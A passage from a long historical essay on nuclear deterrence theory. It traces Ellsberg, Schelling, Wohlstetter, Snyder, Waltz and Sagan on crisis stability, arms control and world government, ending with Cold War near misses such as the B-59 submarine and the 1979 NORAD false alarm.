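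Ellsberg's model measures the danger by what he called the critical risk, the probability of an enemy attack above which a state would do better to strike first. In an invented example, a country would lose 10 million people if it struck first and 100 million if it waited and the enemy struck. It should wait only if the chance of an enemy strike is below 10 percent, and an ambiguous radar report might easily push its estimate higher. If the enemy protected its missiles so well that the country would still lose 95 million people after striking first, the critical risk would rise to 95 percent. Crisis stability requires that neither side gain by striking first, even when it expects war.

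By this standard, some weapons made their owners less safe. In the late 1950s the United States was preparing to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. They would stand in the open near the Soviet Union and take time to fuel, so Soviet forces could destroy most of them in a surprise attack. Ellsberg concluded that such missiles would add little to American retaliation but a good deal to an American first strike, which would give Soviet leaders reason to expect one and to attack first. Wohlstetter also thought that such missiles would tend to provoke a war. The Jupiters in Turkey later became part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

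### Protecting weapons and leaving cities exposed

Schelling concluded that if deterrence depends on retaliation, protecting the weapons matters more than protecting the people. A defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a hydrogen bomb would do little to reassure its residents, but a defence that saved half the American bombers might be enough to prevent the attack. He also argued that a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, while a weapon that can kill only civilians does not. He compared mutual vulnerability to the ancient practice of exchanging hostages, except that each side's population was now held hostage at home.

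Brodie (1959) had reached similar views in *Strategy in the Missile Age*, which dealt with the bomber force, civil defence, limited war and pre-emptive attack. He now presented retaliation as a permanent task, where earlier he had seen it mainly as a way to gain time while politics adapted to nuclear weapons. He stressed how odd this task was, because the force must always be ready but the policy has failed if anyone ever uses it. In a passage that Schelling quotes, Brodie considered whether the United States might need "super-dirty bombs", so that an enemy would fear even the few that got through. He still wanted shelters for the bombers and conventional forces for smaller wars.

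Schelling also questioned the belief that fewer weapons are always safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs a little over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, the enemy needs more than 2,400. With larger forces on both sides, a country that falls slightly behind has less reason to panic, and a country that cheats must hide more missiles to gain an advantage. Schelling called this a simplified picture and didn't offer it as a case for arms races. Among other things, it assumes that one missile can destroy only one missile, which stopped being true when missiles began to carry several warheads that could hit separate targets.

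### Wars that the threat does not prevent

The Eisenhower administration suggested in 1954 that it might answer even local communist attacks with massive nuclear retaliation. Once Soviet bombers could reach American cities, few people believed it would. Wohlstetter agreed with the critics that the United States needed ordinary forces for limited wars, but he rejected their assumption that the nuclear balance ruled out a larger war and so made limited ones safe. A state losing a limited war might come to see a surprise nuclear attack as the lesser risk.

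The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", that greater stability at the nuclear level can mean less stability below it. If both superpowers are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can fight a conventional war without much fear that it will become nuclear. This idea, which became known as the stability-instability paradox, explains how deterrence might work perfectly between two countries while their allies and clients go on fighting.

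Snyder also saw that nuclear weapons might instead discourage even small attacks, because governments would fear that a conventional war between nuclear powers could escalate step by step. Schelling had described how this fear could deter without either side having to make a believable threat to start a suicidal nuclear war. Governments in a crisis act on poor information, delegate decisions and misjudge each other's commitments, so each can see that a limited war might get out of hand even if nobody intends it to. Schelling called a threat that relies on this risk a "threat that leaves something to chance".

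The two arguments are in tension. Leaders have less reason to avoid a war if they are confident they can keep it limited. The nuclear balance restrains them more when they lack that confidence, but only because there is a real chance of disaster. A policy that relied on this restraint would have to keep some risk of nuclear war to prevent smaller wars.

### From hidden submarines to a treaty

Over the 1960s both sides solved the problem Wohlstetter had described. The first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and from 1962 the Air Force put its Minuteman missiles in underground concrete silos. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, plus 656 missiles on 41 submarines. The Soviet Union built its own silos and, from the late 1960s, a comparable submarine force.

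Schelling had already explained why Americans should welcome Soviet submarines that they could not find. If the Soviet government felt sure that its forces would survive an American attack, it would have less reason to strike in a panic. He thought the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union solved the problem first, while hoping that no solution existed.

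Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, tried to settle how much retaliation was enough. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, he and his staff decided that the United States should be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 percent of the population. That would have been about 50 million people, nearly twice the 26 to 27 million Soviet deaths that historians now estimate for the Second World War. The magazine calls the assumptions behind these figures arbitrary. The figures were useful partly because they set a limit, since more missiles added little once the surviving force could do that much damage.

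Missile defence threatened to make deterrence less stable. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and American officials were under pressure to build their own. A defence that can shoot down 100 warheads is nearly useless against an attack with 2,000. But if the country that has it strikes first and leaves the enemy with only 120, the same defence might stop most of the retaliation. Even a poor defence can therefore make a first strike more tempting, and the other side will build more missiles to get through it. When McNamara made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin found it strange to object to a country defending its people.

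Five years later the two governments agreed to limit missile defences. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, each country promised not to build a defence of its whole territory. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missiles. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. Allowing each side to defend a missile field follows the logic of Wohlstetter, who had argued in 1969 for interceptors to protect American silos.

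The treaty is good evidence that both governments could accept mutual vulnerability, but weaker evidence that both believed in it. Defences were expensive and worked badly, and the Soviet Union had reason to fear that the Americans would build better ones. Soviet and American planners still prepared to fight a nuclear war. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides could keep improving their ability to attack silos.

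### Why a world government came to seem unnecessary

The treaty worked without most of what the planners of 1946 had thought essential. No international agency owned anything, no inspectors entered either country, and no court or police force enforced the promises. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and agreed not to interfere with its rival's. Either could withdraw on six months' notice.

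This was possible because cheating would have gained so little. In a disarmed world, a few hidden bombs could have coerced everyone, which is why Brodie had asked for almost perfect control. When each side had thousands of warheads, a few hidden interceptors made no difference, and a nationwide defence would have taken years to build, in view of the satellites. Wohlstetter had agreed with Dunn in 1958 that the smaller and more exposed the forces an agreement allowed, the fewer weapons a violator would need to hide.

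The purpose of arms control had therefore changed. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first printed in 1960, Schelling (2005) pointed out that a country could adopt measures against surprise attack without renouncing a national military policy. He hoped that the armed services might come to support such measures. World federation required governments to give up their forces, which few generals were likely to support.

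Deterrence theory was only one reason the movement for world government faded. The movement had been losing supporters since the Korean War began in 1950, when hope of co-operation with Moscow collapsed. Its aim survived for a while in official language. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement in favour of general and complete disarmament, with a United Nations peace force to keep order afterwards, but nothing came of it. The strategists gave governments a respectable alternative, which they could pursue without settling the conflict that Morgenthau thought they had to settle first.

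The arguments of these years, and the agreements that followed, suggest eight conditions for stable deterrence:

1. Enough of each side's retaliatory force would survive the worst surprise attack that its rival could mount.
2. The surviving forces could receive an order, reach the attacker and get through its defences.
3. The harm they would do is much greater than anything the attacker could gain, even from a complete victory.
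4. Each side knows that the other can retaliate, and a victim would know who had attacked it.
5. The act that each side threatens to punish is so grave and so easy to recognise that its rival believes the threat.
6. Neither side would gain by striking first, even if it expected war, so both can afford to wait when a warning is doubtful.
7. Each government weighs the consequences of its actions and controls its own weapons well enough to prevent accidental or unauthorised attacks.
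8. Neither secret cheating nor a new technology could overturn the balance before the other side noticed and responded.

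## 1959 to 2010: Waltz's argument that deterrence replaced world government

Wohlstetter and his colleagues thought that stable deterrence took a great deal of money and care. Kenneth Waltz started out with a much gloomier view, but he came to think that almost any state with nuclear weapons could manage deterrence, and that deterrence was therefore an answer to the advocates of world government. In 2010, when President Obama was calling for a world without nuclear weapons, Waltz recalled in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that Hutchins and Russell had once declared world government the only alternative to world war. He wrote that they had been wrong because "the alternative to world government proved to be nuclear deterrence".

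### Why war keeps coming back

In his first book, *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz sorted explanations of war into three "images". Morgenthau and Niebuhr blamed human nature. Others blamed particular kinds of state. Liberals expected peace once despots were gone, and Marxists expected it once capitalism was gone. Waltz thought neither approach could explain why wars kept happening, because human nature is the same in peace as in war and states of every political type have fought. He found the lasting cause in anarchy. *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma* (Diskaya, 2012) quotes his conclusion that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it".

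Waltz took his illustration from Rousseau. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, which would feed them all if each kept his place. One man grabs a hare that comes within reach, and the stag escapes. Even a decent man might do this, because he is hungry, he can't be sure that the others would let a hare go, and nobody can enforce the agreement.

By this reasoning, the remedy for war is a world government, because only a world state can end the anarchy that permits war. Waltz accepted the logic but did not think anyone could create such a state, and he agreed with Morgenthau that rival states would not. According to an essay in E-International Relations, an online journal, he mentioned nuclear weapons only briefly in the book and supposed that they might prevent some wars but could not change this anarchy. He left open what would happen to states with hydrogen bombs while there was no world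 government.

### Two great powers instead of many

*Theory of International Politics* (1979) made Waltz the leading realist of his generation. It set out neorealism, the theory that international outcomes follow mainly from anarchy and from the distribution of power among states. Waltz compared states to firms in a market. Economists can predict much about how firms will behave from the number of competitors, without knowing anything about their directors, and he thought he could make similar predictions about international politics from the number of great powers.

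Waltz concluded that a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he compared two crises to show why. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because it would have been alone in the middle of Europe if its ally had collapsed. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and tried to present the United States with a fait accompli. The Americans refused to go along and put heavy financial pressure on one of them. They could do this because their own security did not depend on either ally. Waltz also thought that two great powers watch each other too closely to miss a threat. They may overreact, but at worst this leads to spending on unnecessary weapons and perhaps some limited wars.

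In the 1979 book Waltz also argued that people should not want a world government even if they could get one. States would hand power to a central agency only if it could protect them from each other. To do that, it would have to be stronger than any of them, and the stronger it became, the more each state would gain by controlling it. States that expected such a government would therefore prepare for a civil war over who should run it. Waltz pointed out that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon took place inside states. China's Taiping Rebellion killed up to 20 million people by some estimates, and the American Civil War killed about 600,000. A world government strong enough to prevent such wars might also be a tyranny.

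In 1946 Fox had raised the danger of a worldwide civil war, but Waltz added a reason why making the government stronger might not prevent one. His argument is most persuasive about the transition to world government, while states still have armies with which to fight over the new institution. It is weaker once a world state holds all the major weapons, since rebels would have little to fight with. Someone who expects a nuclear war can also reply that it would kill far more people than the Taiping Rebellion did.

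Waltz seems to have also had a moral reason. Prichard (2024), in *Kenneth Waltz's Kantian moral philosophy*, starts from a 1998 interview in which Waltz called himself "a Kantian, not a positivist", and argues that Waltz valued separate, self-governing states much as Kant had. On this reading, nuclear weapons appealed to Waltz because they might give such states peace without putting anyone in charge of them.

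### Nuclear weapons as a second cause of peace

In 1979 Waltz gave nuclear weapons only a handful of pages and treated them as reinforcing a peace already explained by bipolarity, the presence of just two great powers. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, gave them a much larger role. He asked why 35 years had passed without a general war, when only 21 had separated the two world wars, and pointed to two changes since 1945. One was bipolarity. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 percent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's, so each relied mainly on itself. The other was nuclear weapons, which he called "the second force working for peace".

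The paper's subtitle, "More May Be Better", made it notorious. Waltz expected that ten, twelve or eighteen states would one day have nuclear weapons, and he thought that a slow spread would give the newcomers the peace that the superpowers already enjoyed. He opposed a rapid spread, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. To make this case he had to explain why the superpowers had not fought, and that explanation is also his case against the need for world government. He didn't number its steps, but put in order and joined to what he wrote in 1979 and 2010, they run as follows:

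1. States under anarchy must look after their own security, so war between them is always possible.
2. Rulers want to keep a country that they can go on ruling, and they will not run a serious risk of losing everything for a limited gain.
3. A state whose nuclear weapons could survive an attack can punish the attacker terribly without first defeating his army.
4. Leaders can easily foresee this punishment, because even a very rough estimate of it is bad enough to stop them.
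5. An attacker needs only to think that retaliation might follow, and he will usually expect a state defending its own territory to be more determined than he is.
6. A small force is enough to create this fear, and even a poor state can hide and control a small force.
7. States with such forces will therefore not fight major wars against each other, whatever kind of government they have.
8. The great powers can therefore have peace without a world government, and an attempt to create one would risk civil war or tyranny.

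### Why Waltz thought deterrence was easy

Conventional wars often begin because both sides hope to win, or at least to lose bearably. Waltz observed that in 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory although they thought their forces were about equal. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States hoping that a string of unlikely events would lead to a compromise peace. Nobody could prove such hopes wrong beforehand. With nuclear weapons the course of the battle hardly matters, and Waltz thought leaders would stop considering the risk once they had to ask whether they would lose two cities or ten.

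New technology also matters less. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete. A better missile does not make the enemy's missiles obsolete, because missiles do not have to fight each other. They do have to survive an attack, but Waltz considered that a much simpler problem.

This is a good argument that nuclear weapons prevent wars that leaders start because they wrongly expect to win. But a leader can know what a nuclear war would do and still be wrong about whether a rival will back down.

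Waltz thought American estimates of the damage needed to deter an attack, including McNamara's, were absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would attack Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. A small state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals think it had more. To strike safely, a rival would have to know how many weapons there were, where they were, and that nobody would move or fire them before the strike.

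Wohlstetter had given each of Rovere's ten bombers a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, but he had assumed that the attacker knew where they were. If ten weapons are hidden and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, he destroys them all only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). By the earlier formula, in which an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds L / (G + L), he should attack only if disarming his rival is worth more than about two-thirds of what he would lose if he failed. If he would lose several of his largest cities, few gains would be large enough. The calculation assumes that he has to find each weapon separately, but a spy with a list of the hiding places could expose the whole force at once.

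A new nuclear state, Waltz wrote, has to meet three requirements:

- Part of its force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
- The force must be able to survive without firing early on what may be a false alarm.
- Nobody must be able to set off the weapons by accident or without authority.

Waltz expected new nuclear states to meet these requirements because they would have every reason to, and because the older nuclear states had controlled their first crude weapons when their relations were at their worst.

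An incentive to protect nuclear forces isn't always enough. In the early 1950s the United States had that incentive and far more money than any new nuclear state, but it still left its bombers on open airfields for years. The political scientist Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent on this subject, argued that military organizations often fail to do what their countries need.

Waltz was less worried about unstable or brutal rulers. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered his own people, but he quickly stopped provoking Britain when it seemed that British troops might come. Waltz thought Hitler's calculations before 1939 had been realistic enough that a threat of massive destruction in Germany would almost surely have restrained him. Hitler in 1945 was a harder case, since he might have fired nuclear weapons at anyone as his enemies closed in. Waltz answered that in a nuclear world no country would press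 another to the point of total defeat. He gave much the same answer to Wohlstetter's fear that the Soviet Union might attack in desperation. A failing government could not save itself by striking a country able to retaliate, and other countries would take care not to provoke it, though this required them to notice its desperation in time.

A state still building its first bomb has no nuclear deterrent, so a rival may be tempted to strike before the bomb is finished. The Soviet Union and the United States had both considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, and in June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq. Waltz thought such attacks seldom achieve much. A country attacked early can start again, and an attacker that waits can no longer be sure that the country has no bomb. He judged that Israel's attack had only made Arab governments more determined to get nuclear weapons and more secretive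 about it. These are reasons to expect few preventive attacks, but the peace he described begins only once each rival has got safely through this stage.

### Whose will is stronger

Waltz thought strategists worried too much that a country might not retaliate after a nuclear attack. Retaliation couldn't bring back its destroyed cities and might provoke the enemy to fire more warheads, so an attacker might bet that his victim would hold back. But he would be staking his own country on that bet, and he could never be sure of it. He would also know that people usually care more about keeping their own territory than others care about taking it. Waltz believed weak states could make especially convincing threats, because they could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war.

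Waltz recognised that nuclear deterrence protects territory only where ownership is clear. He argued that nobody would expect Israel to risk national suicide to keep the land it had occupied in the West Bank, so it would still have to defend that land with ordinary troops. This exception is broad, since in Berlin and Kashmir each side could see itself as the defender.

*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of the second edition of Waltz's published debate with Sagan, objects that wars often have no clear attacker. In 1939 Hitler and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland. Neither wanted to fight the other at that point, and war came because neither gave way. If both had possessed nuclear weapons, each might have counted on the other's fear. A government that believed Waltz would have reason to make nuclear threats freely, since it would expect its rival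 to yield, and two such governments could be in serious trouble. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, warned in 1961 that there were few quicker ways to a nuclear war than for both sides to be convinced that neither would fight.

Waltz had already answered part of this. He argued that nuclear weapons push governments to work out, without fighting, whose interests are vital in a dispute. When Hungary rebelled in 1956, the United States assured the Soviet Union that it would not interfere, and Soviet moves against Berlin were tentative and reversible. In the Cuban missile crisis, American commanders promised that an air strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island but could not guarantee the rest, and Waltz thought the danger from the remaining missiles ruled out an attack.

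The reviewer reads the missile crisis differently. Rusk thought at the outset that the crisis could well lead to general war, and the Americans went ahead anyway. Without a settlement, they would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October, even though they believed some of the missiles would be ready to fire by then. The reviewer adds that Soviet foreign policy became harsher, not more cautious, after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The leaders in these cases feared nuclear war and still risked it. That fits the belief that nuclear weapons make leaders more careful, but not the belief that they make a major war almost impossible.

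Waltz also thought that if deterrence failed, a few carefully aimed warheads would sober everyone up and the fighting would soon stop. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) rejected the common belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. President Eisenhower was less confident, and according to the National Interest reviewer, Eisenhower said in private that if the two sides ever started firing nuclear weapons, the United States would have to keep going until it had "finished off the enemy".

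Waltz's reassurance that a nuclear war would end after a few warheads also conflicts with the rest of his argument. As the stability-instability paradox implies, leaders who were sure of this would have less reason to avoid war. Waltz could reply that deterrence only requires leaders to be unsure whether a war would stop there, but then he should be unsure too.

### Did Waltz contradict himself?

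Diskaya finds the 1981 paper incompatible with the 1959 book. In the book, Waltz wrote that war would "be perpetually associated with the existence of separate sovereign states", but in the paper he recommended nuclear weapons to such states as a way to avoid war. Diskaya draws on Campbell Craig's book *Glimmer of a New Leviathan*. Craig thinks Waltz mostly left the danger of thermonuclear war out of his early work because taking a position on it would have made his method less elegant and damaged his standing as a theorist who only analysed. By 1981, Waltz's explanation of peace relied mainly on the fear of nuclear war.

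That fear is a problem for neorealism because it comes from weapons. In Waltz's own terms, the number of great powers belongs to the structure of the international system, while a state's weapons belong to the "unit level", along with its constitution and economy. He had faulted earlier writers for explaining war and peace mainly by what individual states were like, but he was now explaining the longest great-power peace of modern times largely by something individual states had built.

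Waltz defended himself in the 1988 article by saying he had never claimed that structure explained everything. Anarchy explains why war has kept returning for thousands of years, but whether a particular war breaks out depends on the states involved and their circumstances. Because anarchy continues, war "remains constantly possible", yet among states with nuclear weapons the probability of a major war "approaches zero". These claims are consistent, since something can be possible but very unlikely. Waltz wrote that a unit-level change, meaning a change in the states rather than in the system, had "dramatically reduced a structural effect".

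The defence clears Waltz of contradicting himself, but it limits what his theory explains. In 1959 he had claimed that war would keep coming back, not just that it could. If the chance of a major war between nuclear states is really close to zero, anarchy gives no reason to expect one, and neorealism explains much less about those states than about eighteenth-century Europe.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 ended bipolarity, one of the two causes Waltz had given for the peace. The peace continued, which left nuclear weapons as his remaining explanation. Yet in a 2000 essay, *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz still insisted that nuclear weapons "have not altered the anarchic structure of the international political system". The E-International Relations essay raises the question of why, if weapons can outweigh structure, other features of states such as democracy or close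 trading ties could not do the same.

According to E-International Relations, Waltz also argued that deterrence is a relationship between states and depends on how nuclear forces are distributed among them, which would make it part of the structure after all. But he had said that a small force deters as well as a large one if it can survive an attack. If so, comparing the sizes of states' nuclear forces explains very little, although neorealism had relied on such comparisons of power.

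This means that neorealism does not support Waltz's case for a nuclear peace, which has to rely on his argument about the destruction a nuclear war would cause and on the record since 1945. He could still be right about nuclear weapons, even though his explanation fits badly with his other work.

Craig also argues that if fear of nuclear war is strong enough to overcome the pressures of anarchy, it could move people to build a world state, so Waltz was not justified in treating anarchy as permanent. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that human fears cannot change international politics. But a frightened government can decide on its own not to attack, whereas to help build a world state it would have to give up its weapons while its rivals might be hiding theirs. Corbett had already doubted in 1946 that terror could hold a union together.

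### Lower risk and low enough risk

Waltz wrote that deterrence had proved to be the alternative to world government. He was claiming both that deterrence makes war between great powers less likely and that it makes such war unlikely enough for the world to do without a world government.

Waltz's arguments give good support to the claim that deterrence makes war less likely. Rulers don't have to be very rational to see that they would lose more than they could win, and many of the usual reasons for starting a war, such as hope of a quick victory or of gaining safety by conquest, make little sense against a country that can retaliate. The record is consistent with this, though other causes may have contributed. Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, disputes that the weapons made the post-war world stable, and quotes Waltz and the political scientist Robert Art as calling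 the probability of war between the superpowers "practically nil". Waltz himself granted in 1988 that bipolarity, the memory of the Second World War and the growing power of conventional weapons would have made a third world war harder to start even without nuclear weapons. He thought nuclear weapons made it much harder still, because earlier generations had found it so difficult to learn from terrible wars.

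Waltz overstated the record in 2010 when he wrote that states with nuclear weapons had never fought one another, and that this was the only proposition in his field to have passed every test. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Hundreds of soldiers died on each side before the Pakistanis withdrew. Waltz mentioned only that the two countries had gone on for a time spilling blood over Kashmir. His claim holds if it covers only major wars, but those are much rarer, so a few decades without one are weaker evidence. If the chance of a major war had been 1% every year, there would still have been about an even chance of getting through 65 years without one (0.99^65 ≈ 0.52).

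So we might well see the peace that Waltz described whether deterrence were nearly perfect or likely to fail within a century or two. A contributor to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) called Waltz's debate with Sagan a "completely unfair fight", because a single failure of deterrence would prove Sagan right, whereas Waltz needs it to succeed every time. Waltz himself wrote in the 1981 paper that we may enjoy many more decades of nuclear peace, "but we can never have a guarantee".

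If nuclear weapons made great-power wars ten times less frequent but twenty times deadlier, they would double the expected number of deaths in the long run. Waltz recognised that someone might prefer more frequent, less destructive wars to rarer, worse ones. He answered that this choice had effectively disappeared when the United States built the bomb. That is a good answer to people who want to return to a world of conventional armies, but it does not address the world federalists' proposal for a single authority that would hold the weapons so that states could not fight over them.

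In 2010 Waltz argued against abolishing nuclear weapons. He said that nobody could police a ban, that every state would cheat because others might, and that a state which felt its existence threatened would start a mad scramble to rearm. This repeats what Dunn said about treaties in 1946, and it is convincing as long as no authority above states can enforce the ban. It does not answer Hutchins and Russell either, because they would have agreed with it and wanted a world government for that reason.

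That leaves Waltz's 1979 argument that a world government would bring civil war or tyranny. If he is right, deterrence only has to be less dangerous than trying to replace it, and a person could accept a fairly high risk of nuclear war. But if the great powers could build a world state gradually and by agreement, as Craig hopes, then a yearly chance of catastrophe would be a reason to begin, even if Waltz is right that the chance is small.

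## 1962 to 2017: near misses and the charge that peace was luck

Scott Sagan thought that Waltz had confused what states should do with what they actually do when he trusted new nuclear states to protect and control their weapons. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched the history of American nuclear forces for accidents and false warnings and found many more than scholars had known about. In his published debate with Waltz, he used that history to argue that ordinary people in ordinary organizations could cause a nuclear war that none of them wanted.

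This sets Sagan apart from critics who worry mainly about leaders' psychology. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, for example, McDermott (2026) argues that leaders are prone to biases such as overconfidence and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long and difficult one's plans will be. Many new nuclear powers also have personal rulers whom no institution restrains. Sagan's argument would apply even if every leader had excellent judgement.

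### How organizations fail at deterrence

Sagan relied on organization theory, the study of how firms, hospitals and armies behave. A large organization can't think through every case from scratch, so its members follow routines. They often accept the first workable option, and they chase targets that are easy to measure. Some delivery drivers who are paid by the parcel, for example, will leave parcels out in the rain. Departments also compete, so an air force can act sensibly to protect its own budget and leave the country less safe.

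Sagan therefore doubted that states would reliably protect and control their weapons, as Waltz's argument required. He was also less sure than Waltz that rivals would refrain from attacking a state while it built its first bomb.

He thought military officers were more likely than civilians to favour a preventive war because they often believe that war is coming anyway, are trained to favour decisive attacks, and would leave others to govern the defeated country. In 1953 and 1954 the US Air War College worked out a plan to take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow pulled its troops out of Eastern Europe. In June 1954 President Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

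Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war, and Sagan doesn't claim that the United States came close to starting one. He argues that civilian leaders had to reject it, while in some new nuclear states the army runs the government or can ignore civilian leaders. Pakistan's military rulers attacked India in 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons, to take Kashmir before India finished building up its forces.

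The armed forces also resisted measures that would have protected their own weapons, and much of what later made American retaliation secure came from outsiders who overruled them. Wohlstetter's colleagues at RAND had shown how exposed the American bombers were. According to Sagan, Air Force regulations told the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force, to crowd the facilities at each base together to save money on pipes, roads and utilities. SAC resisted the RAND study, and the plans changed only after the analysts went over its head to senior Air Force leaders. Navy leaders did not want the Polaris missile submarine, which they expected to take money from their traditional programmes, and its supporters had to get the backing of a civilian committee. As late as 1956 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC, put the intercontinental missile sixth on the Air Force's list of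 priority weapons.

Soviet officers made their own mistakes. In the early 1970s the Soviet Navy sent unencrypted messages through an undersea cable to its missile submarine base at Petropavlovsk, and it had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. The crew of an American submarine found and tapped the cable. The US Navy learned when and where the missile submarines would patrol, and could send an attack submarine to follow each of them. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no dependable second-strike capability until the early 1980s. Nobody attacked China in those years, so Waltz could use its example too.

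Sagan's account of accidents built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in ways that nobody fully understands and whose steps follow one another so fast that there is little time to correct a mistake. Nuclear forces have both features, and they are fast by design because they must be able to retaliate promptly. Sagan added that people in organizations have reasons to hide mistakes. Commanders find it easier to fire an operator than to change a bad procedure, so operators learn not to report their mistakes.

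He found examples in the Cuban missile crisis. SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody in charge seems to have considered how a launch from that base might look to Soviet intelligence. In Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so they could fire them without anyone else's help. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence, and higher commanders never learned what had happened.

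Safety devices can also cause accidents. The United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles, with sensors that would report a nuclear explosion there. SAC wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs circling above the base. If the bomber had crashed on the station and a bomb had exploded, the radar would have gone dead and the sensors would have reported a nuclear blast, just as in a real attack. A B-52 on this mission crashed near Thule in January 1968, without a nuclear explosion. SAC still planned to fly armed bombers over the station in future crises.

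### Waltz's answer

Waltz's argument required leaders and generals only to be "sensitive to costs", not clever. He expected the same fear that deters attacks to make states look after their weapons. He was not greatly worried about civil war in a nuclear state, because he couldn't see whom the two sides would aim the weapons at.

Waltz's answer is a good one about decisions, since a general considering an attack will probably think harder if the enemy can destroy his country. But fear can't make him notice a fault that nobody has discovered, and it may lead him to demand faster warnings and forces on higher alert, which leave less time to find the fault. Waltz also blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" for the superpowers' enormous arsenals. Sagan asked why the same fuzzy thinking could not produce forces that were too exposed or too easy to set off.

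Waltz's comparison of states to firms suggested an answer to the worry about careless behaviour. Firms don't have to be rational, because badly run ones go bankrupt and the rest learn from them. Sagan replied that a nuclear state that "falls by the wayside" will probably do so by using its weapons. Competition can correct carelessness this way only if others can withstand the failures.

Michael Krepon joked on Arms Control Wonk that Waltz assumed Murphy's Law applied only to missile defences. A reviewer in The National Interest thought Sagan had conceded too much, since his objections suggest that a nuclear world would be safe if everybody managed the weapons properly. Sagan would have to reply that nobody will manage them properly. His examples show many management failures, but the United States survived them all, so the argument depends on how close any such failure has come to causing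 a war.

### The submarine B-59, 27 October 1962

On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo alongside its ordinary ones, as did the three other diesel submarines Moscow had sent towards Cuba. Washington had told the Soviet government what the charges would mean, but the explanation seems never to have reached the crew. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the air inside was hot and foul, and the crew could not reach Moscow.

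Americans learned of the danger only decades later. Vadim Orlov, who had led a radio-interception team on board, said that the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to get the nuclear torpedo ready. The popular science magazine Nautilus repeats a version in which two of the three senior officers wanted to fire the torpedo at a nearby American aircraft carrier and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed the idea.

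Orlov himself remembered an exhausted captain who lost his temper, talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, and calmed down enough to surface. In 1997 Arkhipov described a different danger. He said that after the submarine surfaced, American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on and guns firing close by, and that a captain could easily have dived and concluded that he was at war. Some other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order Orlov remembered. The captains also disagreed about their instructions. The written orders allowed them to fire the nuclear torpedo only on a command from Moscow, but some recalled an admiral telling them to use it if the Americans holed their hull.

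Nobody knows how close B-59 came to firing. In every account, the submarine had lost touch with Moscow and the Americans were harassing it without knowing what it carried. As far as anyone has established, the crew could have fired the torpedo without a code from Moscow. The decision depended on a few tired men. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and he might have sailed on one of the other three boats.

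### NORAD, November 1979 and June 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, at SAC and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers at the command posts held an emergency telephone conference. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Within about six minutes the officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. Data from a simulated Soviet attack, used to test the warning system, had got into the live displays.

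Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Investigators confirmed that the data came from a test, but nobody fully established how it had reached the screens. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger. Marshall Shulman, who advised the secretary of state on Soviet affairs, told the secretary that such false alerts were not rare and that he found the complacency about them disturbing.

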